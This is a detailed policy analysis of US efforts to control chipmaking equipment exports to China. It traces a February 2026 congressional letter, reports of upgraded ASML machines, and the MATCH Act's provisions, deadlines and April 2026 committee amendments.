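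This record qualifies the signatories' argument, because access improved sharply once refusing it had consequences. But it also shows how much the checks depend on Beijing. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, said that China's commerce ministry had become "more forthcoming", but added that its attitude had changed before and that the question was how long the change would last, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022).

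The deadline also works only if Chinese companies expect BIS to carry out the threat. By July 2026, BIS had gone eight months without adding anyone to the Entity List. Legis1, a congressional news service, linked this freeze to the trade truce with Beijing. Companies have less to fear from refusing a check during such a freeze.

Even a completed check may not reveal much about a fab. An immersion machine is easy to find because it is large and hard to move, but the inspector also needs to know which chips the fab makes with it and whether that will change after the visit. The official guide does not mention the delays and security escorts that the signatories complained of, but Kurland's and Estevez's accounts support the underlying point that inspectors need Chinese permission.

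The letter also does not mention that end-use checks cover only goods subject to the EAR. If a Dutch machine is outside those rules, BIS has no licence conditions to verify, however good its access. The Dutch government is then responsible for the checks, and the letter does not discuss what Dutch inspectors can do in China.

### What auditors and lawmakers have reported

The Commerce Department's inspector general has examined BIS's decisions on exports to China, but the review mainly covered paperwork and has little bearing on what an inspector can learn inside a fab. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, the auditors reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found that licensing officers had done enough to reduce the risk of wrongly approving an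 export.

A more troubling allegation came in November 2026. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), the senior Democrats on that committee and on the House Ways and Means Committee wrote that Commerce had approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. The allegation comes from the administration's opponents and concerns chips rather than chipmaking machines. If it is correct, visiting each address before approval would have exposed the problem.

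The same weakness could undermine a countrywide rule if BIS or an allied government still granted licences to some Chinese buyers.

BIS has had more success against exporters. Kessler told Congress of a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment. But investigators can demand records from a company in California much more easily than from a fab in Shanghai.

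### The upgraded immersion machines

The signatories cited a December 2025 *Financial Times* report to show that imported machines could become more capable after delivery. According to Fudzilla's account of the report, *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), Chinese fabs had bought better lenses, sensors and wafer stages (the moving tables that hold wafers under the lens) on the secondary market. The fabs then had independent engineers fit these parts to older ASML machines such as the NXT:1980i.

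These parts improve overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up each exposure with the previous one. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* explains that better stages and sensors can reduce the number of scrapped wafers without changing the light or the numerical aperture. Repeated patterning benefits most because it uses extra exposures.

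ASML may maintain the machines, but it may not improve their overlay or raise their output by more than 1 percent. The company said it follows the law and "does not support system upgrades" beyond what the law permits.

The signatories concluded that the upgraded machines probably exceed export-control thresholds, one of which is overlay. BIS's October 2023 rule used an overlay of 1.5 nm to separate the immersion machines under countrywide control from older models. A 1980i that crossed this line would perform, in that respect, like a machine that ASML cannot sell to China. The signatories' conclusion is plausible but unproven, because the published accounts rely on unnamed sources and give no measurements. They also leave open whether SMIC and Huawei, which both run 7 nm lines on older ASML machines, obtained the full set of parts.

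If the reports are right, governments cannot safely treat the 1980i as a less capable machine just because it leaves the factory that way. This strengthens the case for a countrywide control on new sales. But neither that control nor limits on ASML's own engineers would affect the machines already in China, since other people did the upgrades. Controls on parts would do more, although Tom's Hardware notes that ordinary replacements are hard to tell from upgrades.

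### Foreign parts in Chinese machines

The third step of the argument has the best support. McGuire testified that allied governments restricted only those parts for China that a supplier had specially designed for a machine under countrywide control. Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers, and toolmakers often design a machine to accept parts from several suppliers. A Chinese toolmaker that cannot buy an American part can therefore often buy a Japanese one.

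Later reports suggest the same. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* described Chinese-built immersion machines that depended on critical foreign parts, most notably from Japan. In September 2026, The Next Web published *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

The signatories also warned that China could replace foreign machines "entirely", a much more distant prospect. Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, by McGuire's figures, and a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably not make chips finer than 90 nm. The new immersion machines suggest that the 90 nm limit is becoming outdated, but HotHardware reports that there are far fewer of them than the 131 ASML shipped in a year, and that they trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality.

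### What the signatories asked for

The letter contains five requests. None of them requires Congress to pass a law:

| Request | Who could act |
|---|---|
| Countrywide controls on all machines and parts that China cannot make | Allied governments, under American pressure |
| "Clear and reasonable deadlines" for allies | The State and Commerce departments |
| American action once the deadlines pass, including a bar on US parts in chokepoint machines for China | BIS, by regulation |
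| Countrywide limits on servicing, as far as feasible | Allied governments; BIS for some fabs |
| A briefing within a month on strategy and timing | The State and Commerce departments |

The scope of the first request is unclear. A trade-press article reposted on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, described it as covering "virtually all chipmaking tools" except those China can make. But the exception could be large, because Chinese companies already make many etching and deposition machines. The request is narrower than the Select Committee's proposal, endorsed by McGuire, to cover all equipment for 300-millimetre wafers.

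The signatories did not say how good a Chinese machine must be before its foreign equivalent stops being a chokepoint. Read literally, their wording would take ASML's immersion machines off the list as soon as one Chinese immersion machine worked, which is surely not what they meant. TrendForce had already reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine made by the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng.

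BIS could carry out the American fallback with powers it already has. McGuire proposed that BIS suspend the exemption for 33 allied countries in its foreign direct product rules, and restore it for each country that adopted equivalent controls. The United States built its 2022 coalition for controls on Russia in much the same way. McGuire would have applied the pressure at the start, while the signatories wanted to negotiate first and act after a deadline.

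A bar on American parts could work more directly. BIS could block the export of a part if the foreign buyer intended to put it in a chokepoint machine for China, without having to claim authority over the finished machine. According to McGuire, the advanced machines of both ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on parts that only American firms make, so the two companies could not easily avoid such a bar.

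Servicing is harder for the United States to control alone. BIS already restricts American engineers at advanced fabs, but an ASML engineer from the Netherlands is not a US person. McGuire suggested using General Prohibition 10, a rule against dealing in goods when a violation of the EAR has occurred or is about to occur. BIS would declare that fabs with a footnote 5 listing had probably acquired equipment illegally, or would use it illegally, and would then require anyone servicing it to have a licence. This depends on applying the same presumption to every listed fab, and a foreign toolmaker might well contest that presumption. It also would not cover unlisted fabs, so the countrywide limit the signatories wanted would still need allied cooperation.

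The administration could already do everything in the letter but was not required to, so the main thing a new law could add was an obligation to act.

### What the administration did next

The signatories asked for a briefing by about 9 March. Neither secretary appears to have replied publicly, and there seems to be no public record that the briefing took place. Officials may have briefed the members privately, but the members' later behaviour does not suggest they got what they wanted.

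On 21 April Moolenaar wrote to Rubio again. He asked once more for diplomacy with the Dutch government, this time because ASML reportedly planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography machines to China by the end of the year (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026). In June David Feith, who had handled technology policy on Trump's National Security Council, testified to the Senate Banking Committee that the administration had not yet put into effect policies that included stronger equipment controls and pressure on allies to match them (Feith, *AI and the American Dream*, 2026).

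Kessler appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July, five months after the letter. Kessler's prepared testimony covered penalties, staffing, tariffs and connected cars, but not allied controls on chipmaking machines. The Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026) reported that Kim, a Republican who chairs another of the committee's subcommittees, brought up the status of alignment with Japan and the Netherlands at the hearing.

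In May 2025, Meeks and another Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had already requested a BIS briefing on coordination with allies over chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025).

The truce with China is one likely reason for the lack of visible action. According to Fudzilla's account of the *Financial Times* report, BIS had been preparing tougher limits on ASML's servicing in China, but the truce had put those plans in doubt before the members wrote their letter.

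### Was there a bill in February?

The letter contains requests to two cabinet secretaries and does not mention a bill. Some accounts nevertheless treat it as though it came with new legislation. The article on SemiWiki, for example, refers to a "new set of rules proposed by the group".

Two related bills were already before the House. The STRIDE Act, introduced on 17 November 2025, would direct the Secretary of State to coordinate export controls with allies that have significant chip industries, according to PolicySoup's *STRIDE Act* (2025). TrendForce's *US Lawmakers Could Eye 10-Year Ban on CHIPS Act Grants* (2025) describes the other bill, which would stop chipmakers that receive federal grants from buying Chinese equipment for ten years. Neither bill would impose the ban on supplying China that the signatories wanted.

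No February draft of the MATCH Act has come to light. The earliest known text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), is stamped 7:30 a.m. on 27 March. Staff may have been working on it privately in February, but Baumgartner did not introduce the bill until 2 April, more than three weeks after the deadline for the briefing. The Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) lists Moolenaar and Huizenga among the original cosponsors. It does not list Mast or any of the Democrats who signed the letter, including Meeks, but five Democrats who had not signed the letter cosponsored the bill.

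## The MATCH Act as introduced on 2 April 2026

Michael Baumgartner's bill, H.R. 8170, would turn most of the February requests into legal duties with set dates. Two senators, Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim, announced a companion bill the same day and introduced it as S. 4281 on 13 April. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, supported their bill. The House bill later had 28 co-sponsors, 19 Republicans and 9 Democrats, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), a page from the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker.

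The House and Senate versions share a basic design but differ on several points that would matter to an allied government, including how long the law would last. ChinaTalk, however, considers them identical in substance, apart from the Senate's greater emphasis on "positive incentives" for allies.

### The deadlines

The deadlines in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would run from the day the bill becomes law. The head of BIS and the Secretary of State would have to meet them, in coordination with the Secretaries of Energy and Defense.

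| Days after enactment | What the agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start asking allied supplier countries for matching controls |
| 60 | Send Congress a list of the equipment and facilities that the law covers, and update it yearly |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks, possible incentives, and which countries have not matched US controls |
| 150 | Publish tighter rules for American exporters; certify that all allied supplier countries have matching controls, or list those that do not |
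| 180 | Report to Congress on the controls in force, and yearly after that |

The rules for American exporters would apply regardless of what allies do. They would put all covered American machines under a countrywide control and impose "comprehensive" restrictions on covered facilities in China. An ally would not have to copy these rules word for word, but its controls would need to have "the same practical effect."

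If the agencies could not certify that every allied supplier country had matching controls, they would have to extend American rules abroad:

- Covered machines and parts from a country on the list would come under a countrywide control, with a policy of denial.
- Companies in that country could not ship covered facilities any item that the US is able to bring under the EAR.
- Anyone servicing such an item in a covered facility would need an American licence, which BIS would refuse.

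The same rules would apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but nearly all of the trade at stake is with China.

The sponsors described the test for allies as easier than it is. According to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act; Level the Global Playing Field* (Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts, 2026), the US would step in if allies could not "demonstrate progress" within 150 days. Under the bill, an ally must have implemented the controls by then, and progress only helps to justify an extension. The bill is less strict with the US government, since it sets no date for the rules extending American controls abroad.

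The word "all" also makes certification harder than it looks. An allied supplier country is any country, other than a country of concern, that produces covered equipment, including components. Germany, where Zeiss makes optics, would therefore probably count along with the Netherlands and Japan. A single country without matching controls would prevent certification. The export bans would then apply only to the countries on the list, but the servicing rule has no such limit. If the Netherlands had matched American controls and Japan had not, a Dutch engineer would still need an American licence to repair a machine at a covered facility, unless the agencies lifted the requirement.

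The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring a separate judgment on each country. It also gives the administration more discretion. Before extending controls to a country, the agencies would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with it and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that did not want a confrontation with the Netherlands could decline to certify this. It would miss a statutory deadline but would not have to issue the rules.

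### Extending, lifting and ending the controls

The agencies could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed. They would have to certify that the delay was in the interest of national security despite the risk of Chinese stockpiling, and that an allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards full alignment. They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime.

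This waiver fits badly with the rest of the House timetable. The report due on day 180 must certify that all the relevant exports and servicing already need an American or allied licence, under a policy of denial. If the agencies used the full extension, the part about allied licences might not be true until day 240.

The House waiver also appears to cover the rules for American exporters, which share the 150-day deadline. The Senate waiver covers only the certification about allies, so American companies could come under the new rules 90 days or more before their foreign competitors do.

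Once an ally had put all the required controls in place, the agencies could lift or modify the American controls on its exports, but they would not be obliged to. If the ally later weakened or dropped its controls, the agencies would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding out.

The House bill would expire five years after enactment, while the U.S. Senate version has no expiry date. ChinaTalk writes that the act would carve equipment controls "into stone", which is fair for the Senate text but much less so for the House text. Once the House bill expired, BIS could keep the same controls under its general powers or drop them without asking Congress.

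Until then, a president could not offer to relax the controls in trade talks with Beijing. ChinaTalk sees this as an advantage for American negotiators, who could tell the Chinese that the matter was out of their hands. The article acknowledges that the administration would still have some freedom in how strictly it interpreted and enforced the law. Outsiders could do little about lax enforcement, because the bill adopts a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and from the usual route to judicial review. A toolmaker would find it hard to challenge the rules in court, as would anyone trying to force the agencies to issue them on time.

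### Which machines the bill covers

A machine or component is generally covered if no country of concern makes it "in high volume and with capabilities comparable to those of" the global market leader's product. This fixes a problem with the February letter, whose wording could have released foreign immersion machines from controls as soon as a single Chinese one worked.

The Senate text defines "high volume" and "comparable", which the House text leaves undefined. The volume must be enough to meet 75 percent of current demand from all countries of concern. The capabilities are comparable if chipmakers outside those countries, choosing a tool for mass production, would be indifferent between the two products or would prefer the Chinese one. The comparison must take account of cost, speed, reliability and precision.

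Suppose fabs in the countries of concern need 100 etching machines of a certain type each year. If Chinese companies can make 60, the foreign version remains covered however good the Chinese machines are. If they can make 80, it is covered only if chipmakers elsewhere would still choose the market leader's machine. This standard is demanding because the market leader's machine would still count as a chokepoint even though a Chinese fab might be content with a local one that was somewhat slower but cheap and safe from foreign controls.

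Both versions apply the test as of the date of enactment. On a literal reading, a Chinese toolmaker could catch up in 2028 and its foreign competitors would still be barred from selling in China. The control would then protect the Chinese company from competition without denying China anything.

Some equipment is covered whatever the agencies think of the Chinese alternatives:

- all immersion DUV machines
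- cryogenic etching equipment, which cuts deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and is useful for flash memory with many layers
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the metal-filled holes that connect the stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory
- cobalt deposition equipment, used for some of the finest wiring in advanced chips
- all machines, materials and software that already need an American licence for any destination in a country of concern.

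The House text adds that the named tools are covered "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". BIS had used overlay to separate ASML's newer immersion models from the 1980i, but reports of upgraded machines in China had since cast doubt on that distinction. The minimum list also avoids arguments over claims about Chinese tools. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) cites a Korean report that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE is already selling an immersion machine capable of 10 nm. ASML's machines would remain covered even if that were true.

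Both bills cover a further group of equipment by default, but the agencies can remove items from it. In the House bill, the group is everything in Commerce Control List categories 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993. The Senate bill includes only 3B993. Neither includes 3B994, the other category that McGuire named in November.

Older dry lithography machines are not on the minimum list as a class, but many could still meet the general test because Chinese lithography is far behind. The bill's effect on ASML would therefore depend partly on how the agencies applied the test to these machines, which had received little attention in Washington.

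### Which facilities the bill covers

The controls on covered facilities extend well beyond chokepoint equipment. A facility can be covered because of what it makes or who is behind it.

The bill covers any fab in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips, unless the fab already existed at enactment and still has a foreign owner and operator. It also covers every facility belonging to certain companies, even facilities that make only older-generation chips. The bill names Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and it includes SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by citing a 2022 law that bars federal agencies from buying their chips starting in December 2027. That ban extends to the three companies' subsidiaries, affiliates and successors (Cassidy, 2023, *NDAA Prohibits Government Purchase and Use of Certain Semiconductors*).

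The bill also covers every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, in response to the February warning about foreign parts in Chinese machines. A Japanese supplier could no longer sell a Chinese toolmaker an electrostatic chuck, or any other part within potential US jurisdiction, after an American supplier had refused. The House text opens with a statement of Congress's views that lists ten Chinese toolmakers, including NAURA, AMEC and SMEE. This statement has no legal force of its own, and the Senate version of it lists only the five chip companies.

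To stop evasion, the House bill also covers any facility that one of these companies has ever owned or controlled, or that manufactures at its direction. SMIC, for example, could not remove a fab from the controls by selling it. The bill extends to the facilities of their affiliates and of any company that has a joint venture, a joint research agreement or a "similar type of arrangement" with one of them.

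That last clause is very broad. Chinese fabs that help local toolmakers develop new machines would often have an agreement of this kind. The clause also has no geographical limit, so on a literal reading, a European company's factories in Europe could be covered facilities if the company had a research agreement with Huawei. The sponsors almost certainly did not want that, and the agencies would probably read the clause more narrowly. In a drafting error, it also refers to companies listed in a paragraph that contains no such list.

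### How the bill reaches foreign goods

The bill uses the term "applicable item" for anything that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR. This includes foreign products that are made with American technology or contain any controlled American content. The $70 million immersion machine, whose 15 percent American content is below the usual 25 percent threshold, would be an applicable item even if ASML had removed nearly all of the American parts.

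If ASML removed the rest, the machine would still contain chips. The bill covers foreign products with chips "presumptively" designed or made, directly or indirectly, with technology, software or equipment under US control. Because of this presumption, BIS does not have to trace the origin of each chip in a machine. The House Select Committee on the CCP had recommended much the same approach, arguing that chips made with American technology already gave BIS a straightforward legal basis for controlling any foreign chipmaking machine.

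Parts of this are already law. The law firm Thompson Hine explains that any amount of American-origin chips can be enough to bring certain foreign machines bound for China under US export controls, though BIS exempts many allied exports. The bill would end those exemptions for any ally that missed the deadline. For covered facilities, it would also restrict more than chipmaking equipment. A Japanese company could not send SMIC an office printer, for example, because almost anything electronic contains a chip that would trigger the controls.

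The agencies could also use the ban on American parts that the February letter suggested, either alone or with direct controls on finished machines. For ASML, an obvious part to ban is Cymer's light source.

### An immersion machine for a fab making older chips

The hypothetical Fab B described earlier is an unlisted Chinese company that makes 28 nm chips for cars and wants to buy an immersion machine from ASML. When Baumgartner introduced the bill, existing rules generally allowed ASML to sell Fab B a 1980i with a Dutch licence.

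Under the bill, Fab B's products would not affect whether it could buy an immersion machine, because the bill covers all such machines and its countrywide control applies to every Chinese-owned buyer. If the Dutch government matched American controls, it would refuse the licence itself. Otherwise, BIS would extend its jurisdiction and refuse an American licence. Fab B could not argue for an exception, because the bill requires a policy of denial.

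ASML could also no longer repair Fab B's existing immersion machines, because the bill's definition of countrywide controls includes servicing. The House sponsors' summary, published by the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, mentions only sales when it describes the countrywide ban. The Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts lists both sales and servicing.

Fab B could still buy foreign equipment that was not covered, unless the fab itself was a covered facility. It would probably be one if it had agreed to help a Chinese toolmaker develop an etching machine, and it would then lose access to nearly all foreign equipment.

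Losing such customers would substantially reduce ASML's sales. Sterling (2026) reported for Reuters that China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's sales in 2025 and that the company expected 20 percent in 2026. CSIS gives 27 percent for 2025, probably because the two figures count different kinds of revenue. Immersion machines make up only part of those sales, but the bill would also affect the servicing of machines that ASML sold years ago.

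### A repair visit to SMIC

Suppose a 1980i breaks down at SMIC and ASML sends a Dutch engineer. BIS can already stop an American engineer from working at SMIC's advanced fabs, but according to van Gerven, the Dutch government still allowed servicing in China when the bill appeared. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), implies that ASML stopped servicing its high-end machines in China in April 2024, but van Gerven and ChinaTalk contradict this.

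The bill covers all of SMIC's facilities, so it does not matter whether this one makes 7 nm or 90 nm chips. The Dutch government would have to require a licence for the visit and refuse it, and the United States would do so if the Dutch did not.

The bill defines servicing to include remote work, so the rule would cover an ASML engineer in Veldhoven who talked SMIC's staff through a repair by telephone. The definition also lists software updates, training, troubleshooting, process adjustments and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance".

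The ban on exports to covered facilities includes spare parts. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is vague about whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying replacement lasers if ASML had to stop serving those facilities. For SMIC, the introduced text seems clear enough. A laser from either company is almost certainly an applicable item, so neither could send SMIC one once American rules applied to its country. It is less clear whether an administration would enforce this against Gigaphoton.

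Enforcement against the Dutch engineer would be harder still, since the engineer is not a US person and may never have handled an American export. The introduced text orders the agencies to require a licence without explaining how. In practice, the threat would be to ASML as a company. ChinaTalk mentions fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. ASML depends on American parts for its machines worldwide, so it would probably comply long before the United States had to impose any of these penalties.

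### A machine for a Korean- or Taiwanese-owned fab in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have large fabs in China. The bill's countrywide controls exclude a fab that existed on the date of enactment and "remains owned and operated by" a company if both the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered outside the countries of concern. A new fab would not qualify, and an existing one would lose the exemption if its owner sold it to a Chinese company. Sterling reported that the bill would prohibit ASML from selling older DUV machines to South Korean and Taiwanese companies in China, but the text contradicts this for existing fabs.

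The exempt fabs must still follow the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own rules on equipment. They used to have "validated end-user" status, which let them receive most American equipment without individual licences. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it would end the arrangement. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* (2025) lists one Samsung company and two now owned by SK Hynix that would lose the status on 31 December 2025. TSMC's fab in Nanjing lost it too, according to Fortune (2025).

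BIS said it would grant licences for the companies to operate their existing fabs, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. It then approved annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*, 2025). BIS is therefore likely to license an American etching machine to replace a worn-out one, but not to enlarge a production line. The MATCH Act would not change that policy or require the Netherlands or Japan to adopt it.

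However, the exemption appears in the definition of countrywide controls and in the part of the facility definition about advanced production, but not in the part about ties to Chinese companies. If Samsung had a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, its fab in China could become a covered facility even though it is foreign-owned. This would give Samsung a strong reason to avoid such agreements, which the sponsors may welcome, but a company could also lose its exemption because of a minor research project.

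### The sponsors' case

The sponsors said the bill would fix two faults in the existing controls. The first, which Ricketts called "Entity-Based Gaps", is that Chinese companies use subsidiaries and front companies to get around restrictions on named buyers. The second, "Allied Asymmetry", is that allied companies sell China tools and servicing that American companies may not. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* makes the same argument but uses the more tactful term "multilateral gaps".

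The bill would put countrywide controls on a list of covered equipment, a direct response to front companies. For everything else, it would still rely on controls based on names and corporate ties, and would make them much broader. Officials would have to find out who owned a Chinese fab, who had owned it before, and whom it did research with. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, overstates the change when it describes the bill as replacing a "broken" entity-based approach.

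The argument about allies is partly about fairness. "This status quo puts American companies last," Ricketts said. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who endorsed the bill, complained that the United States had borne the costs of controls while foreign suppliers could "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". The House Select Committee on the CCP had reached a similar conclusion from the toolmakers' sales to already restricted companies.

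The complaint is strongest where American companies compete directly with Tokyo Electron. It applies to servicing as well as sales, and ChinaTalk says servicing can bring in up to 25 percent of a toolmaker's income. But no American company makes immersion machines, so only the security benefits can justify banning them, not fairness.

The bill would also create equality partly by placing new limits on American companies. Cryogenic etching equipment, for example, comes from Lam and Tokyo Electron, and both would lose their Chinese-owned customers for it. Lam might lose them first, since the House text sets a date for the American rules but not for extending them to Japan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) later added a clause intended to keep American rules from getting ahead of allied ones.

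American toolmakers had wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules they did, but many did not want the ones in this bill. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the introduced version alarmed the industry in the United States and abroad, and that one expert called it a "runaway train".

Supporters also argued that the bill put diplomacy first. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it "prudent" to work with allies first and impose controls on them second. The FDD brief likewise favoured cooperation, with unilateral controls as a last resort. The bill follows that order, but 150 days is a short time for a foreign government to change its export law, and the agencies could take the first 60 to tell Congress which machines they meant. Allied governments objected to the extension of American jurisdiction itself, and a longer deadline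 would not have resolved that objection.

### From the letter to the bill

Each of the five February requests has a counterpart in the bill:

| February letter | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| Allies should control all machines and parts that China cannot make | Same aim, with a test for comparable Chinese products, a minimum list and a policy of denial |
| "Clear and reasonable deadlines" | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 |
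| American action if allies miss the deadline, including a bar on US parts | American action becomes compulsory, through jurisdiction over foreign machines, a bar on parts, or both |
| Countrywide limits on servicing "to the extent feasible" | No servicing of covered equipment at Chinese-owned sites, or of any applicable item at covered facilities |
| One briefing within a month | A briefing within 90 days, then yearly reports |

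The bill's largest addition to the letter's requests is its treatment of covered facilities. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, called entity-specific controls "valuable" but did not ask for new ones. The bill would cut off whole companies, including Hua Hong and every Chinese toolmaker, from almost all American and allied goods. It also drops the feasibility qualification from the letter's servicing request, although American power over foreign companies is least certain in servicing.

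The February letter's signatories asked for countrywide controls without mentioning an exception for foreign-owned fabs, but Baumgartner and his co-sponsors exempted existing ones in their bill. They also left out the Select Committee's proposal to control all equipment for 300-millimetre wafers, so an unlisted Chinese fab making older chips could still buy many of its machines abroad.

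## What the House Foreign Affairs Committee changed in April 2026

Baumgartner rewrote the MATCH Act before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it. The committee took up the new version on 22 April as a substitute for the entire introduced text. The substitute gives allies more time, drops several types of machine and leaves more room for licences, but is stricter than the original in a few places. Baumgartner reused the substitute's wording in June, in an amendment to the annual defence bill published by the House Rules Committee.

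| | Introduced text | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Exports of chokepoint equipment to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required; policy of denial | Licence required; no stated policy |
| Machine types listed by name | Immersion DUV, cryogenic etching, through-silicon via and cobalt deposition tools | None; the text cites export classifications instead |
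| Chipmakers covered by name or by reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Research and joint-venture partners of Chinese companies | Covered | Not covered as such |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Some press accounts describe a different compromise. Tom's Hardware reported that a draft of 16 April kept the 150-day deadline and all five company names. The substitute, stamped 20 April, contains neither.

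### The new timetable

If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the main dates would be:

| | Introduced text | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies identify the machines and facilities | 1 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Agencies update Congress on talks with allies | 31 March | 30 April |
| Deadline for allies | 30 May | 28 August |
| Deadline with the full extension | 28 August | 27 October |
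| Agencies certify that exports and servicing need licences | 29 June | 29 June |

The substitute's ordinary deadline is therefore the latest possible deadline in the introduced text. Allies would also have 150 days to act after the agencies identified the machines, up from 90. Neither version sets a date for the American rules that would follow if an ally failed to act, so ASML would not necessarily lose its Chinese customers on 28 August.

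Baumgartner did not move the certification date to match, so on 29 June the agencies would have to certify that all the relevant exports and servicing already needed an American or allied licence, two months before allies had to require one. In the introduced text, this mismatch arose mainly if the agencies used the extension.

The extension would be hard to use. In the substitute, it applies only to the certification about allies, so BIS would still have to tighten the rules for American exporters by day 240. A new clause also forbids any extension that would let allied controls fall short of American ones in practice, or harm the technology leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. An extension would ordinarily leave allied controls weaker, because its purpose is to give an ally more time to catch up. The agencies could avoid this conflict by delaying the American rules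 as well, but the text gives them no clear authority to do so.

### Which machines remain covered

The House bill as introduced let the agencies remove items in categories 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993. The substitute makes the first two categories compulsory and keeps only one paragraph of the third, 3B993.f.1, which deals with lithography. It also covers any machine for which the United States or an allied supplier country already requires a licence for all of China under a presumption of denial. If an allied country adopts such a control, BIS could therefore have to adopt one too.

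That one paragraph determines whether all immersion DUV machines remain covered. BIS classifies lithography machines partly by the finest feature they can print and partly by overlay, which is how accurately they align successive exposures. The substitute includes machines that meet 3B993.f.1 but requires the agencies to disregard subparagraph f.1.b.2, the overlay condition. A machine that can print finely enough would therefore be covered regardless of its overlay.

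BIS's lithography controls usually set the resolution cut-off at 45 nm. By the Rayleigh formula, ASML's immersion machines can print down to about 36 nm and the best dry machines to about 52 nm. If the 45 nm figure applies here, the paragraph covers all of ASML's current immersion machines, including the 1980i, and no dry ones. The substitute therefore very probably still covers immersion machines "regardless of overlay", though few readers would recognise the rule in its new form. Freifeld, who saw an earlier draft of the substitute, also reported that the countrywide restriction on immersion machines remained.

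Dropping the overlay condition closes a possible loophole. Under it, an old immersion machine with poor overlay might have stayed outside the ban, and a Chinese fab could have bought and upgraded it. Dry machines could still be banned under the general test if the agencies found that China made nothing comparable in high volume.

The change to cryogenic etching is harder to assess. An unlisted fab making older chips could still buy these tools under the substitute, but not under the introduced text. Lam and Tokyo Electron keep those potential customers, although few are likely to need such specialised equipment. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called the change somewhat cosmetic because existing controls already kept these tools from Chinese chipmakers, but the existing American rules that Tom's Hardware describes elsewhere apply to fabs making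 advanced chips.

Baumgartner's substitute also corrected a flaw in the general test, which had tied the comparison with Chinese machines to the date of enactment. The substitute dropped that date and required a review every year. The agencies could then release a machine from the controls once China made a good equivalent, unless the machine was in one of the compulsory categories.

The substitute is more demanding than the original on parts. The agencies must consider electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, optics, lasers and certain power components. If they decide that one of these is not a chokepoint, they must explain why and certify that the government has no information to the contrary. They would find it difficult to certify this for Zeiss's optics or Cymer's light sources. However, the clause cites the wrong paragraphs for the parts and companies concerned, which might give a reluctant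 agency an excuse.

### Which companies remain covered

The substitute removes the broadest part of the introduced definition of a covered facility. A fab would no longer be covered just because SMIC had once owned it or because its owner had a research agreement with Huawei. Samsung could work with a Chinese toolmaker without the risk that its existing fab in China would become a covered facility under that clause.

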